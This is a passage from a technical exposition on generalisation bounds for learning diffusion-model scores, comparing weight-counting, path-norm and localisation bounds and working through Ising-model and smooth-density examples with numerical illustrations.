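| 1 | 150,000 | 5.3 | 79 million |
| 5 | 630,000 | 34.5 | 2.2 billion |
| 10 | 1,230,000 | 76.0 | 9.3 billion |
| 20 | 2,430,000 | 165.9 | 40 billion |

Increasing width raises the requirement much less than increasing depth. Doubling M from 400 to 800 in the five-block network adds as many weights as doubling L, but it raises the requirement only to 4.2 billion, because the second bracket stays at 34.5. The norm bound matters least, since doubling B to 400 adds about 10 per cent.

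The transformer bound of Bai and colleagues has the same structure. For L layers with M attention heads, embedding dimension D and hidden width D′, they bound the excess loss by order √(L²(MD² + DD′)/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The L² remains under the root even though they clip the internal vectors after every layer to control the sensitivity to the weights.

C = 1 is a generous choice. If we keep the constants in the union bound over the first net, with v = b/2 and the sensitivity derived above, the bound requires about 60 billion examples for the five-block network at the middle noise level, even without the contribution of the chains. The logarithm of the size of the net is about 61 for each of the 1,260,300 weights, or 77 million in total. Reordering the 400 hidden units of a block does not change the function the network computes, so the net contains duplicates, but removing them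 for all five blocks would lower the 77 million by only about 10,000.

A logarithm of 61 per weight corresponds to specifying each weight to 88 binary digits, whereas computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. The class of ResNets with 32-bit weights is finite, with at most 2^(32p) members, so Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound apply without a net or an estimate of sensitivity. In the same example, this cruder argument lowers the required n from 60 billion to 22 billion. Depth enters only through p, so the required n grows like L instead of L². The second factor of L therefore comes from covering real-valued weights and is unnecessary for networks stored at a fixed precision. The required n still grows with the number of weights, which is enough to make the bound useless for realistic image networks.

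### A network for small photographs

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The same proportions as before give D = 9,216 and M = 12,288. With L = 10 and B = 400, the first bracket is now 1.16 billion and the second is 82.9. With C = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound on the gap is about 1,390, or 1,990 with the full count of weights. Neither figure improves on the guarantee from clipping alone, which keeps the loss from exceeding 4.

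The formula would give the trivial value of 4 only with 6 billion images, and 0.1 only with 9.6 trillion. If the weights are restricted to 32 bits each, the finite-class argument still gives about 2,900 with its constants included. Even for a class with no hidden units, only input and output maps with D = d = 3,072, the formula would give 34 with L = 1 in the logarithm. With 50,000 images of this size, a bound based on the number of weights is therefore vacuous for any ResNet whose internal vector is at least as large as the image.

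The theorem gives an upper bound on the worst gap in the class, so it doesn't show that a trained network's gap is large. A class of networks with 2.3 billion weights certainly contains some that fit 50,000 noised images and do badly on others, but the bound doesn't determine whether training finds one of them.

### What counts as an example

The theorem assumes n independent pairs (x_i, g_i), whereas practical training draws fresh noise every time it returns to an image. A run that visits each of 50,000 images 2,000 times uses 100 million noised images, and it is tempting to put n = 100 million into the formula. This would be a mistake, because noised copies of the same image are not independent draws from the distribution of noised data. (Even this n would leave the bound for the CIFAR-sized network at 31.)

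Suppose, as an extreme case, that the only training example in the two-point problem is x = +1. However many noise samples we draw for it, a network whose denoiser always returns +1 has zero empirical risk. Its population risk at the middle noise level is still 4, because half of all data points are -1 and the estimate misses each of these by 2.

For a fixed network, we can calculate how much fresh noise helps. Take the unclipped network f(z) = 0.5 - z, whose population risk is 1.25. Its expected loss, averaged over the noise, is 0.54 if the clean point is +1 and 1.96 if it is -1. With k noise draws per example, the variance of its empirical risk is

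(0.5 + 2/k)/n.

The 0.5 comes from the choice of data points and the 2/k from the noise. One draw gives 2.5/n, ten give 0.7/n, and unlimited draws give 0.5/n. For this network, redrawing the noise helps at most as much as having five times as many examples. The benefit varies between networks. For f(z) = -z, the expected loss is the same at both data points, so averaging over the noise removes all the randomness.

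Mei and Wu's uniform bound does not improve when each loss is replaced by its average over the noise. The average still lies between 0 and 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴, and averaging does not make the differences in the third condition any larger. The proof therefore works with the same constants, and n is the number of data points. Bai and colleagues similarly take n to be the number of training sequences, although each sequence contains many labelled examples.

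In *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling*, Huang, Jiang and Wu (2026) define an empirical risk that uses the exact expected loss over all noise draws for each of the n data points. Their networks are ResNets that take t as an input and have unclipped output. Averaging over the noise partly replaces clipping, because it leaves only the data point x random, and x lies in a ball of known radius. The averaged loss therefore has a finite upper limit, b̄, when the weights are bounded.

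Replacing one data point changes the largest gap in the class by at most 2b̄/n. The largest gap therefore stays close to its expected value by McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent variables. Huang and colleagues bound that expected value by twice the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the averaged losses can correlate with random signs attached to the n data points. They bound this complexity by chaining over nets of weights, and the result is again of order 1/√n.

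The weakness of this approach is the size of b̄, which multiplies the whole bound. For ReLU networks, b̄ contains the factor exp(2LB²), where B here limits each matrix separately. With five blocks, that factor is about 22,000 for B = 1 and 2 × 10^17 for B = 2. Depth also enters the covering argument through the number of weights and the logarithm of the sensitivity, as it does for Mei and Wu. Because of clipping, the exponential growth in Mei and Wu's theorem appears only inside the logarithm. Huang and colleagues describe b̄ as a coarse bound, typically much larger than the error of a trained network. They also assume that the same bound in terms of x and z limits the size of the regression target at every t down to zero. For Gaussian noise, the target grows without bound as t approaches zero, so applying the result requires a positive cut-off time.

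### One network per noise level

Mei and Wu train a separate network for each of the N noise levels, using the same examples and the same noise vectors g_i. The N fits are therefore dependent, but a union bound does not require independence. Applying the theorem at each level with failure probability η/N makes all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 - η, and changes the term log(1/η) to log(N/η). For η = 0.05 and 1,000 levels, the term rises from 3.0 to 9.9. In the five-block example, it is added to 21.8 million. Having N times as many weights in total does not loosen the bound, because the theorem is applied to each level's network within its own class.

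In practice, the usual choice is a single network that takes t as an input, shares its weights across all levels and minimises a loss averaged over them. An average of bounded losses is bounded, so the same argument applies directly to the averaged loss, without a union bound over levels. Huang and colleagues instead prove their bound at each fixed t and then integrate it over t. The integration needs the bound to hold at all levels at once, which a separate bound for each t does not guarantee. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the time-averaged loss would fix this problem in the proof. A bound on the average is weaker than N separate bounds in one respect, because it allows a few levels to be much worse than the rest. For example, a gap that averages 0.1 over 1,000 levels may be as large as 1 at a hundred of them.

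## Tighter bounds from weight norms and localisation

Counting weights gives a useless bound for image networks because every weight adds to the bound, however small it is. The size limit B matters only through a logarithm. Norm-based bounds depend instead on how large the weights are and can ignore how many there are. Localisation leaves the class of networks unchanged and compares networks on the same examples, where much of the randomness cancels.

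### Correlation with random signs

Norm-based bounds usually go through Rademacher complexity. For a class F of real-valued functions and points z_1, …, z_n, it is

Rad(F) = E max over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i ξ_i f(z_i),

where the ξ_i are independent random signs, +1 or -1 with equal chance, and E averages over them. The signs have nothing to do with the data, so a function can match them only by luck, and a richer class offers more chances of luck. A single function has complexity 0. A class that contains a function for every pattern of ±1 on the n points has complexity at least 1.

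To relate Rademacher complexity to the generalisation gap, we imagine a second training set. The population risk is the expected empirical risk on that set, so the gap is an average difference between paired losses from the two sets. Swapping the members of a pair changes the sign of their difference but not its distribution, so we can attach random signs to the differences. The largest excess of R over R̂ in the class is therefore, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. By a contraction lemma, if the loss changes at most K times as fast as the network output, the complexity of the losses is at most K times that of the outputs.

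We can calculate the complexity exactly for the straight lines f(z) = az with a between -2 and 0. The best a is either 0 or -2, depending on the sign of Σ ξ_i z_i, and the complexity is about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 with 10,000 examples. The clipped loss at the middle noise level changes at most 5.66 times as fast as the output, so the expected largest gap is at most 2 × 5.66 × 0.008 = 0.09. McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.11 for 95 per cent confidence. The total is 0.20, which matches the bound from the fine covering net for the same lines, but this calculation doesn't need a net.

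### Depth in norm-based bounds

For a deep network, the usual method removes one layer at a time. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most a. A weighted sum of functions correlates best with the signs when all the weight sits on one function, so the layer multiplies the complexity by at most a. A further factor of 2 arises because weights can have either sign. The ReLU adds nothing, by the contraction lemma. For inputs in [-1,1]^d, a network with L layers then has complexity at most

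(2a)^L √(2 log(2d)/n).

The width does not appear in the bound, but the required n grows with the depth L like (2a)^(2L), which is a factor of about a million for a = 1 and ten layers. In the covering argument for ResNets, only the logarithm of such a product entered the bound.

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training* (Gupta, Parulekar and colleagues, 2023) compares its own bound with the 2020 bound of Block and colleagues for fully connected ReLU networks with L layers and p weights, each at most Θ in absolute value. The 2020 bound contains the square of a Rademacher complexity, which the paper estimates using a norm-based result by Sellke. Each layer contributes a factor Θ√p to this estimate, so the required number of samples n grows like (Θ²p)^L, apart from a power of L. (The paper prints √L for this power, but squaring the estimate gives L.) In the paper's own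 bound, the dependence on architecture is pL log Θ.

For p = 1,000 and Θ = 2, the older bound is 6.4 × 10^10 with three layers, and the newer one is about 2,100. With six layers and the same number of weights, they are 4 × 10^21 and about 4,200.

Much of this improvement comes from measuring the class differently. Gupta and colleagues take a union bound over a net of networks, and the logarithm of the net's size is about pL log Θ, so they are counting weights, as Mei and Wu do. They also use a weaker measure of accuracy that ignores a small fraction of the noised points. The exponential figure of (Θ²p)^L for the older bound, by Block and colleagues, is a worst case, because Θ√p is the norm of a layer that holds all p weights at their maximum size. Their bound can be far better if the network's layers have small norms.

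### Path norms

A product of layer norms is a crude summary of a ResNet, in which most of the signal may bypass most of the blocks. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, measure the network along its paths instead. A path runs from one input coordinate to the output, and at each block it either skips the block or passes through one hidden unit. Its weight is the product of the absolute values of all the weights it meets, times 3 for every hidden unit. The weighted path norm is the sum over all paths. For a ResNet with a single output, where |W| denotes W with every entry replaced by its absolute value, it is the sum of the entries of

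|W_out| (I + 3|W1||W2|) ⋯ (I + 3|W1||W2|) |W_in|,

with one bracket for each block. E and colleagues prove that the ResNets with weighted path norm at most Q have Rademacher complexity at most

3Q √(2 log(2d)/n)

on inputs in [0,1]^d, whatever their depth and width.

The factor 3 removes the bound's dependence on depth. The proof is by induction over the blocks. Each hidden unit takes as input a combination of earlier hidden units and the original input coordinates. The induction hypothesis is that the earlier units with norm 1 have complexity at most ρ = √(2 log(2d)/n). Because the coefficients can have either sign, the earlier units contribute up to 2ρ, and the input coordinates contribute another ρ. The total is 3ρ, but the definition of the norm divides the permitted coefficients by 3, so the bound for the new unit is again ρ. Skipping a block does not increase the bound. The ordinary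 path norm lacks this correction, and E and colleagues obtain a factor of 2^L when they use that norm.

Besides having a depth-free complexity bound, the class must contain a good approximation to the target. E and colleagues give the example of the spectral complexity norm. With that norm fixed, the complexity bound does not grow with depth, but the class shrinks as layers are added. In their construction, keeping the same target in the class requires a norm that grows like (LM)^(3/2). The weighted path norm avoids this growth for targets in the Barron space, which consists of suitable averages of ReLU units. If the target has Barron norm β, some ResNet has squared error at most 16β²/(LM) and weighted path norm at most 12β. When training adds a penalty on the path norm, the final error is therefore of order 1/(LM) + 1/√n, and enlarging the network never loosens the bound. Sub-Gaussian label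 noise worsens the bound only by logarithmic factors.

Whether the path-norm bound is tighter than the finite-class bound depends on the network. The ramp network from the two-point example has a weighted path norm of 19.9, with 3.4 from its direct paths and 8.2 from each of its two hidden units. With 10,000 examples and the largest noised point at its typical value of 3.4, the path-norm bound on the gap is about 39. The finite-class bound is 1.2 for a class with only the ramp network's 21 weights, each stored in 32 bits. The path-norm bound stays at 39 as we add units and blocks, so it is the smaller of the two once the class has more than about 21,000 weights. At that size, both bounds are far above the limit of 8 that clipping guarantees, so the path-norm bound's advantage is useful only with many more examples.

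Dense networks can have enormous path norms. Suppose ten blocks have D = 9,216 and M = 12,288, as in the CIFAR-10 example, with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/D in W2 and 1/M in W1. The operator norms of these matrices are only about 2, but each block multiplies the path norm by about 20,000, so ten blocks multiply it by about 10^43. Path norms are useful when a network is large but only a few of its paths carry much weight.

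| Bound | Limits on the class | How the required n depends on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Wu | Number of weights, operator norms | About L² at fixed width |
| Gupta and colleagues | Number of weights p, largest weight Θ | pL log Θ |
| Block and colleagues, as Gupta and colleagues apply it | The same | (Θ²p)^L, times a power of L |
| E and colleagues, weighted path norm | Q | Q², independent of depth and width |
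| E and colleagues, ordinary path norm | Q | 4^L Q² |

For diffusion models, the crucial question is whether the score has a small path norm. *Score-based generative models break the curse of dimensionality* (2024) assumes something close to this. Boffi and colleagues describe its condition as requiring that a network with a low path norm can approximate the logarithm of the data density relative to a Gaussian. The sample-size bound then has no explicit dependence on d, although they note that factors exponential in d remain in the final rate. The condition excludes data on a lower-dimensional surface, which have no such density.

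### Comparing two losses on the same examples

All the bounds on the gap so far shrink no faster than 1/√n. That rate is right for the gap of a single network, because its empirical risk fluctuates by that much. But training only has to rank networks, which depends on the differences between their losses. Sampling error that affects two losses equally cancels in their difference, as it did for the straight lines in the toy training set.

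Compare a network f with the true score. Its excess loss on one example is

h_f = (1/d)(‖f(z) + g/σ_t‖² - ‖s_t(z) + g/σ_t‖²)

= (1/d)(‖f(z) - s_t(z)‖² + 2⟨f(z) - s_t(z), Δ⟩), with Δ = s_t(z) + g/σ_t.

Here Δ is the label noise, which has mean zero given z. By the loss identity, the mean of h_f is the score error of f, which we now call r. Gupta and colleagues start from the same decomposition.

When f is close to the score, both terms are small, and so are their fluctuations. In the two-point example at the middle noise level, let f be the true score plus a constant c. Then h_f = c² + 2cΔ, with mean c² and variance 4c²C_t, or 3.6c². With 10,000 examples and c = 0.02, the average excess loss has mean 0.0004 and standard deviation 0.00038, so the error is barely detectable. The empirical risk of the true score alone has a standard deviation of 0.016. An analysis that bounds each risk separately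 therefore cannot detect squared score errors much below 0.016, which is 40 times the 0.0004 in this example.

Clipping extends this to every network in the class when the data lie in the cube. The excess loss is 1/d times the inner product of f(z) - s_t(z) with the sum of f(z) + g/σ_t and s_t(z) + g/σ_t. Both of these vectors have length at most 2λ_t√d/σ_t². With b = 4λ_t²/σ_t⁴ as before, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

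h_f² ≤ 4b · (1/d)‖f(z) - s_t(z)‖², and therefore Var(h_f) ≤ 4b r.

The variance is at most proportional to the score error, which is the property that produces the faster rate.

### From the variance to a rate of 1/n

Bernstein's inequality is a refinement of Hoeffding's that uses the variance as well as the range. For a class of K clipped networks, Bernstein's inequality and a union bound show that, with probability at least 1 - η, every network satisfies

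r - ĥ_f ≤ √(8b r τ/n) + 2bτ/(3n), with τ = log(K/η),

where ĥ_f is the average excess loss on the training set. Suppose for now that the class contains the true score. The empirical risk minimiser does at least as well as the true score on the training set, so its ĥ_f is at most zero. Its score error must then satisfy

r ≤ √(8b r τ/n) + 2bτ/(3n).

The unknown r appears on both sides. Ignoring the small last term and dividing by √r gives r ≤ 8bτ/n. Including that term raises the bound to 9.4bτ/n. Both bounds shrink at the rate 1/n, with no square root.

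Solving the inequality by repeated substitution explains the name localisation. With a million networks, 10,000 examples, b = 8 and η = 0.05, we know at the start only that r is at most 8. Putting 8 into the right-hand side, without the small term, gives r ≤ 0.93. The minimiser must therefore lie among the networks with score error at most 0.93, whose excess losses fluctuate less, and substituting 0.93 gives 0.32. Further rounds give 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12, and the sequence converges to the fixed point, 0.11.

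With the small term, the bound is 0.13, compared with 0.47 from Hoeffding's inequality and the basic inequality for the same class. With a million examples, the bounds fall to 0.0013 and 0.047, respectively.

If the class doesn't contain the score, we compare the minimiser with the best network V. The excess loss of V has mean equal to the approximation error, and Bernstein's inequality keeps its average on the training set below about twice that value. The same algebra then gives

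score error ≤ 4 · approximation error + 15b log(2K/η)/n.

For any θ between 0 and 1, splitting the square root differently replaces the factor 4 with 1 + θ, but makes the second term proportional to 1/θ. A small θ is worthwhile if the approximation error is fixed and large. The basic inequality has a factor of exactly 1, so with enough data it can give the better guarantee for a class with large approximation error.

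For infinite classes, local Rademacher complexity replaces the union bound. Let ψ(r) be the complexity of the excess losses of networks with score error at most r. The estimation error is then bounded by the solution of r = ψ(r), up to constants and a confidence term. For networks with p weights, ψ(r) is of order √(b p r/n) up to logarithms, so the solution is of order bp/n, again up to logarithms.

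### Why a small norm does not give 1/n

Block and colleagues had already obtained a fast rate in 2020. They bound the score error by the squared Rademacher complexity of the class plus a term of order d/n, up to powers of log n and a factor for the size of the functions. For the class of all bounded Lipschitz functions, this gives n^(-2/d). For neural networks, they note that norm-based bounds on the complexity can imply a rate of 1/n if the empirical error is small.

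In denoising, a network that has learned the score does not meet that condition, because its empirical risk is close to the positive constant C_t. Squaring the complexity is justified when the labels are noise-free, as in the proposition Block and colleagues start from, but not in general.

To see why, suppose a regression problem has 100 equally likely types of input, the true value for each type is +0.1 or -0.1, and each label is the true value plus Gaussian noise of variance one. With 10,000 examples, each type has about 100 labels, and their average has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the true value itself. This is the two-point problem at the middle noise level again. If the signs of the 100 values are random, no method can bring the expected squared error below about 0.0045.

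The true function belongs to the class of all assignments of 100 values whose squares sum to at most 1. The Rademacher complexity of this class is about 0.01, so its square is about 0.0001. Without label noise, one example of each type would determine every value exactly. With noise, the error is 45 times the squared complexity. Logarithmic factors could account for this gap at n = 10,000 but not for large n. With √n types and values of ±n^(-1/4), the complexity is still about 1/√n, so its square is about 1/n, while the error is about 0.45/√n.

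Localisation does not help here, because a bound on the norm allows many functions that have small error but still correlate with the noise. The 1/n rate comes from limiting the number of weights. The Lipschitz rate of n^(-2/d) is doubtful for the same reason. Boffi and colleagues cite a slower rate, n^(-2/(d+2)), for learning Lipschitz functions.

Boffi and colleagues' own theorem has the slower dependence on the norm. For data in a subspace of dimension k, they let the permitted norm of their shallow networks grow with the sample size n like n^((k+1)/(2(k+5))). Their bound on the score error contains a term of order n^(-2/(k+5)), which is the growth rate of the norm divided by √n. For k = 2, the norm grows like n^(3/14) and the term falls like n^(-2/7).

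### Shallow networks with a chosen width

Liu and colleagues use both kinds of limit at once. Each coordinate of their score network is a sum of m ReLU units. A path-norm budget keeps the output from growing too fast, and the width m controls the number of weights. In October 2026 they proved, for each fixed t > 0, a bound on the score error with two main terms:

- an approximation term of order m^(-(d+3)/d), which shrinks as the network gets wider;
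- an estimation term of order m/n, up to logarithms, which grows with the width.

The proof follows the steps above, with truncation in place of clipping. It bounds the variance of the truncated excess loss by a constant times its mean, bounds the local Rademacher complexity with a covering argument, and solves for the fixed point.

Setting the two terms equal gives m of order n^(d/(2d+3)), and the score error is then of order

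n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)).

The exponent is 0.8 for d = 1 and 0.57 for d = 10, and it approaches 1/2 as d grows. The overall rate is therefore much slower than 1/n, because the network has to grow with the data. Localisation still improves the rate considerably. Without it, the estimation term would be √(m/n), and the same balance would give an exponent of (d+3)/(3d+6), which is 0.36 for d = 10 and approaches 1/3. With all constants set to 1, an error of 0.01 in ten dimensions would require about 3,500 examples with localisation and about 350,000 without.

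The actual constants are far larger than 1. The coefficient of m/n contains 281,600 d²(d+3), which is about 366 million for d = 10, multiplied by further factors. One of these grows like the square of the path-norm budget, so the bound's dependence on the budget is not only logarithmic.

The good exponent in high dimensions also depends on strong assumptions about the data. The data must have a bounded density with sub-Gaussian tails and with derivatives of order up to about d/2, whose size relative to the density grows at most polynomially. In ten dimensions this means eight derivatives. Gaussian mixtures satisfy these assumptions, but Ising models do not because they have no density.

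### Can ResNets reach 1/n?

Mei and Wu thought that localisation might give their ResNets a rate of 1/n, but no proof appears to have been published by December 2026. For data in the cube, however, the argument needs only steps that have already been established.

With weights stored in 32 bits the class is finite, and the inequality for K networks applies directly. Since log K is at most 22.2p, the score error is at most four times the approximation error plus

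15b(22.2p + log(2/η))/n.

Real-valued weights require a covering net. If its radius is of order 1/n relative to the sensitivity of the network, then replacing a network by its nearest neighbour in the net changes the average losses only by an amount of order b/n. The finer net adds log n for every weight, and the estimation term becomes

C (λ_t²/σ_t⁴) (p[L log(LB) + log(1/λ_t) + log n] + log(1/η))/n.

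This bound scales with n, p and L as the square of Mei and Wu's bound, up to factors of log n. Sparse coding would take more work because its label noise is unbounded.

The closest published result is in *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025), which extends localisation to unbounded losses. Its estimation term is of order SL/n up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of non-zero weights and L the number of layers. The paper defines its network class by sparsity, depth, width and the size of the largest weight, whereas Mei and Wu limit the operator norms.

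A proof for ResNets would matter most when the number of examples is much larger than the number of weights. For the five-block network with d = 100 and 32-bit weights, if the class contains the score, a score error of 0.2 λ_t²/σ_t⁴ requires 5.2 billion examples with localisation and 22 billion with Hoeffding's inequality. An error of 0.02 λ_t²/σ_t⁴ requires 52 billion and 2.2 trillion, respectively.

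For a network with more weights than examples, p/n is larger than √(p/n), so the faster rate gives a worse bound. For the ten-block CIFAR-10 network, the localised bound on the score error is about 38 million, while the slow-rate bound on the gap is about 2,900.

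## How large a network the score requires

The bound on the generalisation gap is looser for a larger class of networks, so the number of examples we need depends on how small a network can be while still approximating the score well. That size depends on the data. General-purpose constructions for a density in d dimensions use a number of weights that grows exponentially with d. Theorems that require fewer examples assume more about the data, for example that they follow a graphical model or lie near a low-dimensional surface.

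### Denoising an Ising model by iteration

An Ising model gives each vector x of d coordinates ±1 a probability proportional to exp(½⟨x, Γx⟩), where Γ is a symmetric matrix of couplings with zeros on its diagonal. Coordinates i and j tend to agree if Γ_ij is positive and to differ if it is negative.

The denoiser m_t(z) is the mean of x given the noised point z. Bayes' rule gives this conditional distribution by multiplying the probability of x by exp(-‖z - λ_t x‖²/(2σ_t²)) and normalising. Since ‖x‖² = d for every configuration, the only part of this factor that depends on x is exp(⟨h, x⟩), with h = λ_t z/σ_t². The denoiser is therefore the mean of an Ising model with the same couplings and an extra field h_i on each coordinate.

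Computing this mean exactly takes a sum over 2^d configurations, about 10^30 for d = 100. A classical approximation from statistical physics avoids the sum. If we knew all the other coordinates, the mean of x_i would be tanh(Σ_j Γ_ij x_j + h_i), by the same calculation as in the two-point example. We do not know them, so we replace each x_j with its own unknown mean m_j. This gives d equations for d unknowns,

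m = tanh(Um + h),

where U = Γ and tanh acts on each coordinate separately. The solution also minimises a function called the variational free energy, and for this reason Mei and Wu call the resulting error variational.

For two coordinates with coupling 0.4 and a noised point with h = (0, 1), the exact denoiser is (0.289, 0.762), but the equations give (0.313, 0.809). Both of the equations' values are too large because coordinate 2 raises the mean of coordinate 1, and this raised mean then raises the mean of coordinate 2 again, although it carries no new information about coordinate 2. Physicists subtract this feedback using the Onsager reaction term. Mei and Wu allow for this by letting U be Γ minus a correction matrix, which may depend on the noise level but not on z.

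We can solve the equations by repeated substitution, starting from m = 0:

m_(ℓ+1) = tanh(U m_ℓ + h).

In the example, the estimates are (0, 0.762), (0.296, 0.762), (0.296, 0.807), (0.312, 0.807) and (0.312, 0.809). Suppose the operator norm of U is at most A, where A < 1. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most A. The solution has length at most √d, so after L steps the squared error per coordinate is at most A^(2L).

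### From iterations to residual blocks

Algorithm unrolling turns each step of an algorithm into a layer of a network. Engineers had used it to design denoising networks long before 2023. Mei and Wu use it to prove that a ResNet of moderate size approximates the score.

Their network keeps three vectors of length d in its D = 3d working coordinates: the current estimate m_ℓ, the rescaled input z/σ_t² and a vector of ones. The input map sets the estimate to zero and fills in the other two. Each residual block then performs one iteration. Its hidden units compute ReLU(Um_ℓ + h - w_j) for thresholds w_j, and a weighted sum of these units gives a piecewise linear approximation of tanh(Um_ℓ + h). A residual block can only add to its input, so a few more hidden units subtract the old estimate. After L blocks, the output map applies Tweedie's formula. The ramp network for the two-point distribution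 is a small version of this design.

If the straight pieces stay within ζ of tanh, every iteration adds an error of at most ζ per coordinate. Later iterations shrink the errors of earlier ones, so the total is at most ζ(1 + A + A² + …) = ζ/(1 - A). The approximation takes about 2/ζ hidden units per coordinate, which makes ζ of order d/M. Squaring and adding the error from stopping after L steps gives, up to a constant,

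ResNet error = d²/(M²(1 - A)²) + A^(2L).

Width reduces the first term and depth the second. The depth only has to grow like the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

### Three errors and their price

Mei and Wu's Theorem 1 combines this construction with their bound on the gap. It requires D = 3d, M ≥ 4d and a norm bound B of at least 7(M/d) log M + √d + 1/t_min, where t_min is the lowest noise level at which the sampler uses the score. With probability at least 1 - η, the score error per coordinate at every noise level the sampler visits is then at most

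C (λ_t²/σ_t⁴) (variational error + ResNet error + generalisation error).

The variational error is the mean squared distance per coordinate between the true denoiser and the solution of m = tanh(Um + h). The generalisation error is the square-root bound for ResNets with D = 3d and is the only term that contains n.

The theorem gives no useful accuracy at its smallest width, M = 4d, because the construction uses all its hidden units to subtract the old estimate and add a constant, leaving none to approximate tanh. The 2.2 billion examples required for five blocks and d = 100 therefore control the gap for a class of networks for which the theorem gives no useful approximation guarantee.

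The table illustrates the trade-off for A = 1/2, d = 100 and t_min = 0.05, with all constants set to 1. It lists combinations of L and M that reduce both the ResNet error and the generalisation error to a target with little compute.

| Target for each error | Blocks L | Width M | dD + LDM | Examples n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,100 | 690,000 | 970 million |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2,600 | 3.15 million | 1.1 trillion |
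| 0.001 | 6 | 7,300 | 13.2 million | 810 trillion |

Reducing the error tenfold requires roughly a thousandfold increase in the number of samples, n. A factor of 100 comes from the 1/√n rate, and the rest comes from the larger network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, n grows as the target error to the power -5/2.

Much of the weight count, and of the n it requires, comes from the network class and has little to do with Ising models. All L blocks in the construction have identical weights, but the class lets them differ. If the class required the blocks to share weights, it would still contain the construction, but the weight count in the middle row would fall from 3.15 million to 810,000 and the required n would fall to about 280 billion. Even 810,000 is far more than the 4,950 couplings in an Ising model with 100 coordinates. A network with the iteration built in and only U left to learn would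 have about 5,000 free parameters, but its designer would have to know in advance that the data follow an Ising model.

### When the variational error is small

Theorem 1 assumes that A is below 1 and that the variational error is finite. The bound is useful only if that error is small, and Mei and Wu verify that it is small in a few cases.

If the operator norm of Γ is below 1/2, no correction is necessary, and the variational error is at most

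4/(1 - 2‖Γ‖) · (1/d) Σ_ij Γ_ij².

The proof compares the mean of tanh(ℓ_i) with tanh of the mean of ℓ_i, where ℓ_i = Σ_j Γ_ij x_j + h_i is the total field on coordinate i. The two are close if ℓ_i has small variance, and a known inequality for Ising models with weak couplings bounds that variance.

When all couplings equal γ/d, the bound is 4γ²/((1 - 2γ)d), or 0.032 for γ = 0.4 and d = 100. This bound is loose because Mei and Wu bound the squared difference between the two quantities by the variance, while the Taylor expansion they use bounds the difference itself by about 0.4 times the variance. Using the Taylor bound gives a variational error of order 1/d², which is below 0.0002 in this example. Mei and Wu do not consider this regime particularly interesting, because such a distribution is close to one with independent coordinates.

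The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is a harder test. Its couplings are independent Gaussians with variance γ²/d, so some pairs of coordinates attract each other and others repel. The equations need the reaction term to give the right means. With that term included, the variational error tends to zero as d grows, provided γ is below 1/4. The proof extends to γ of about 0.41, where the bound 2γ + γ² on the norm of U reaches 1. The proof gives no rate, so we cannot say how large d has to be for the error to be small. Mei and Wu conjecture an error of order 1/d.

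Efficient samplers for this model exist for every γ below 1. Researchers have proved that no stable algorithm can sample from it when γ is above 1, and Mei and Wu conclude that no network can represent its score efficiently in that range. Their conclusion is plausible but needs a further step, because the proof covers only stable algorithms and a network with large weights may not be stable.

The construction also works for other graphical models. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the visible coordinates depend on J hidden ones that are absent from the data. The network keeps estimates for both groups, so d + J replaces d in the width requirement. For filling in missing parts of an image, the known pixels add a fixed influence on the unknown ones. In sparse coding, a different increasing function replaces tanh.

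More data cannot reduce the variational error in the theorem, because this error is the distance between two fixed functions, the true denoiser and the solution of an approximate equation. A larger ResNet in the proof doesn't reduce it either, since it only follows the approximate solution more closely. Mei and Wu suggest using more accurate approximations, such as higher orders of the Plefka expansion, to reduce this error.

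The floor applies to the bound but not necessarily to a trained network, because training selects the network with the lowest loss, whether or not it imitates the iteration. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate of the exact denoiser is tanh(h_1 + artanh(tanh(0.4) tanh(h_2))). This function is smooth, so a ResNet with enough hidden units can approximate it as closely as we like, and the network's score error can fall below the variational error.

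The variational error also typically shrinks as the dimension d grows. Mei and Wu caution that this apparent blessing of dimensionality does not show that high-dimensional scores are easier to learn, because their result is only an upper bound.

### Smooth densities

For data without a known graphical structure, the traditional assumption is that the density is smooth. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, consider densities on the cube [-1,1]^d with smoothness β. Roughly, such a density has β derivatives, although their definition (a Besov space) also admits some densities with jumps. They also assume that the density lies between two positive constants on the cube and is infinitely smooth near the cube's boundary.

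They approximate the density by a sum of N simple bumps, each a product of piecewise polynomials in one coordinate. Gaussian noise blurs each coordinate independently, so a blurred bump is still a product of one-dimensional functions, and a small network can compute it at every noise level. The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, and the division is the reason for the positive lower bound. A network with about N non-zero weights, apart from logarithms, then has a total squared score error of order N^(-2β/d)/σ_t². (Results of this type usually give the total over all coordinates.)

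The size of the network has to depend on n. At a fixed noise level, localisation gives an estimation error of order N/n. Setting this equal to N^(-2β/d) gives

N = n^(d/(d+2β)), and a score error of order n^(-2β/(d+2β)).

The dimension appears in the exponent, which is the curse of dimensionality. With β = 2 and all constants equal to 1, a score error of 0.01 requires the following:

| Dimension d | Network size N | Examples n |
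|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 320 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | 10^50 | 10^52 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 10^1536 | 10^1538 |

To make do with 10 million images of CIFAR-10 size, we would have to assume that the density has more than 600 derivatives.

Oko and colleagues' proof of the estimation rate has a gap. Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Generalization error bound for denoising score matching under relaxed manifold assumption*, point out that the proof bounds the mean square of the excess loss by its largest absolute value times its mean. This bound is valid for nonnegative quantities, but the excess loss can be negative. For the earlier network equal to the true score plus 0.02, the excess loss has mean 0.0004 and absolute value at most 0.114, but its mean square is 0.00144, more than thirty times the product of the two.

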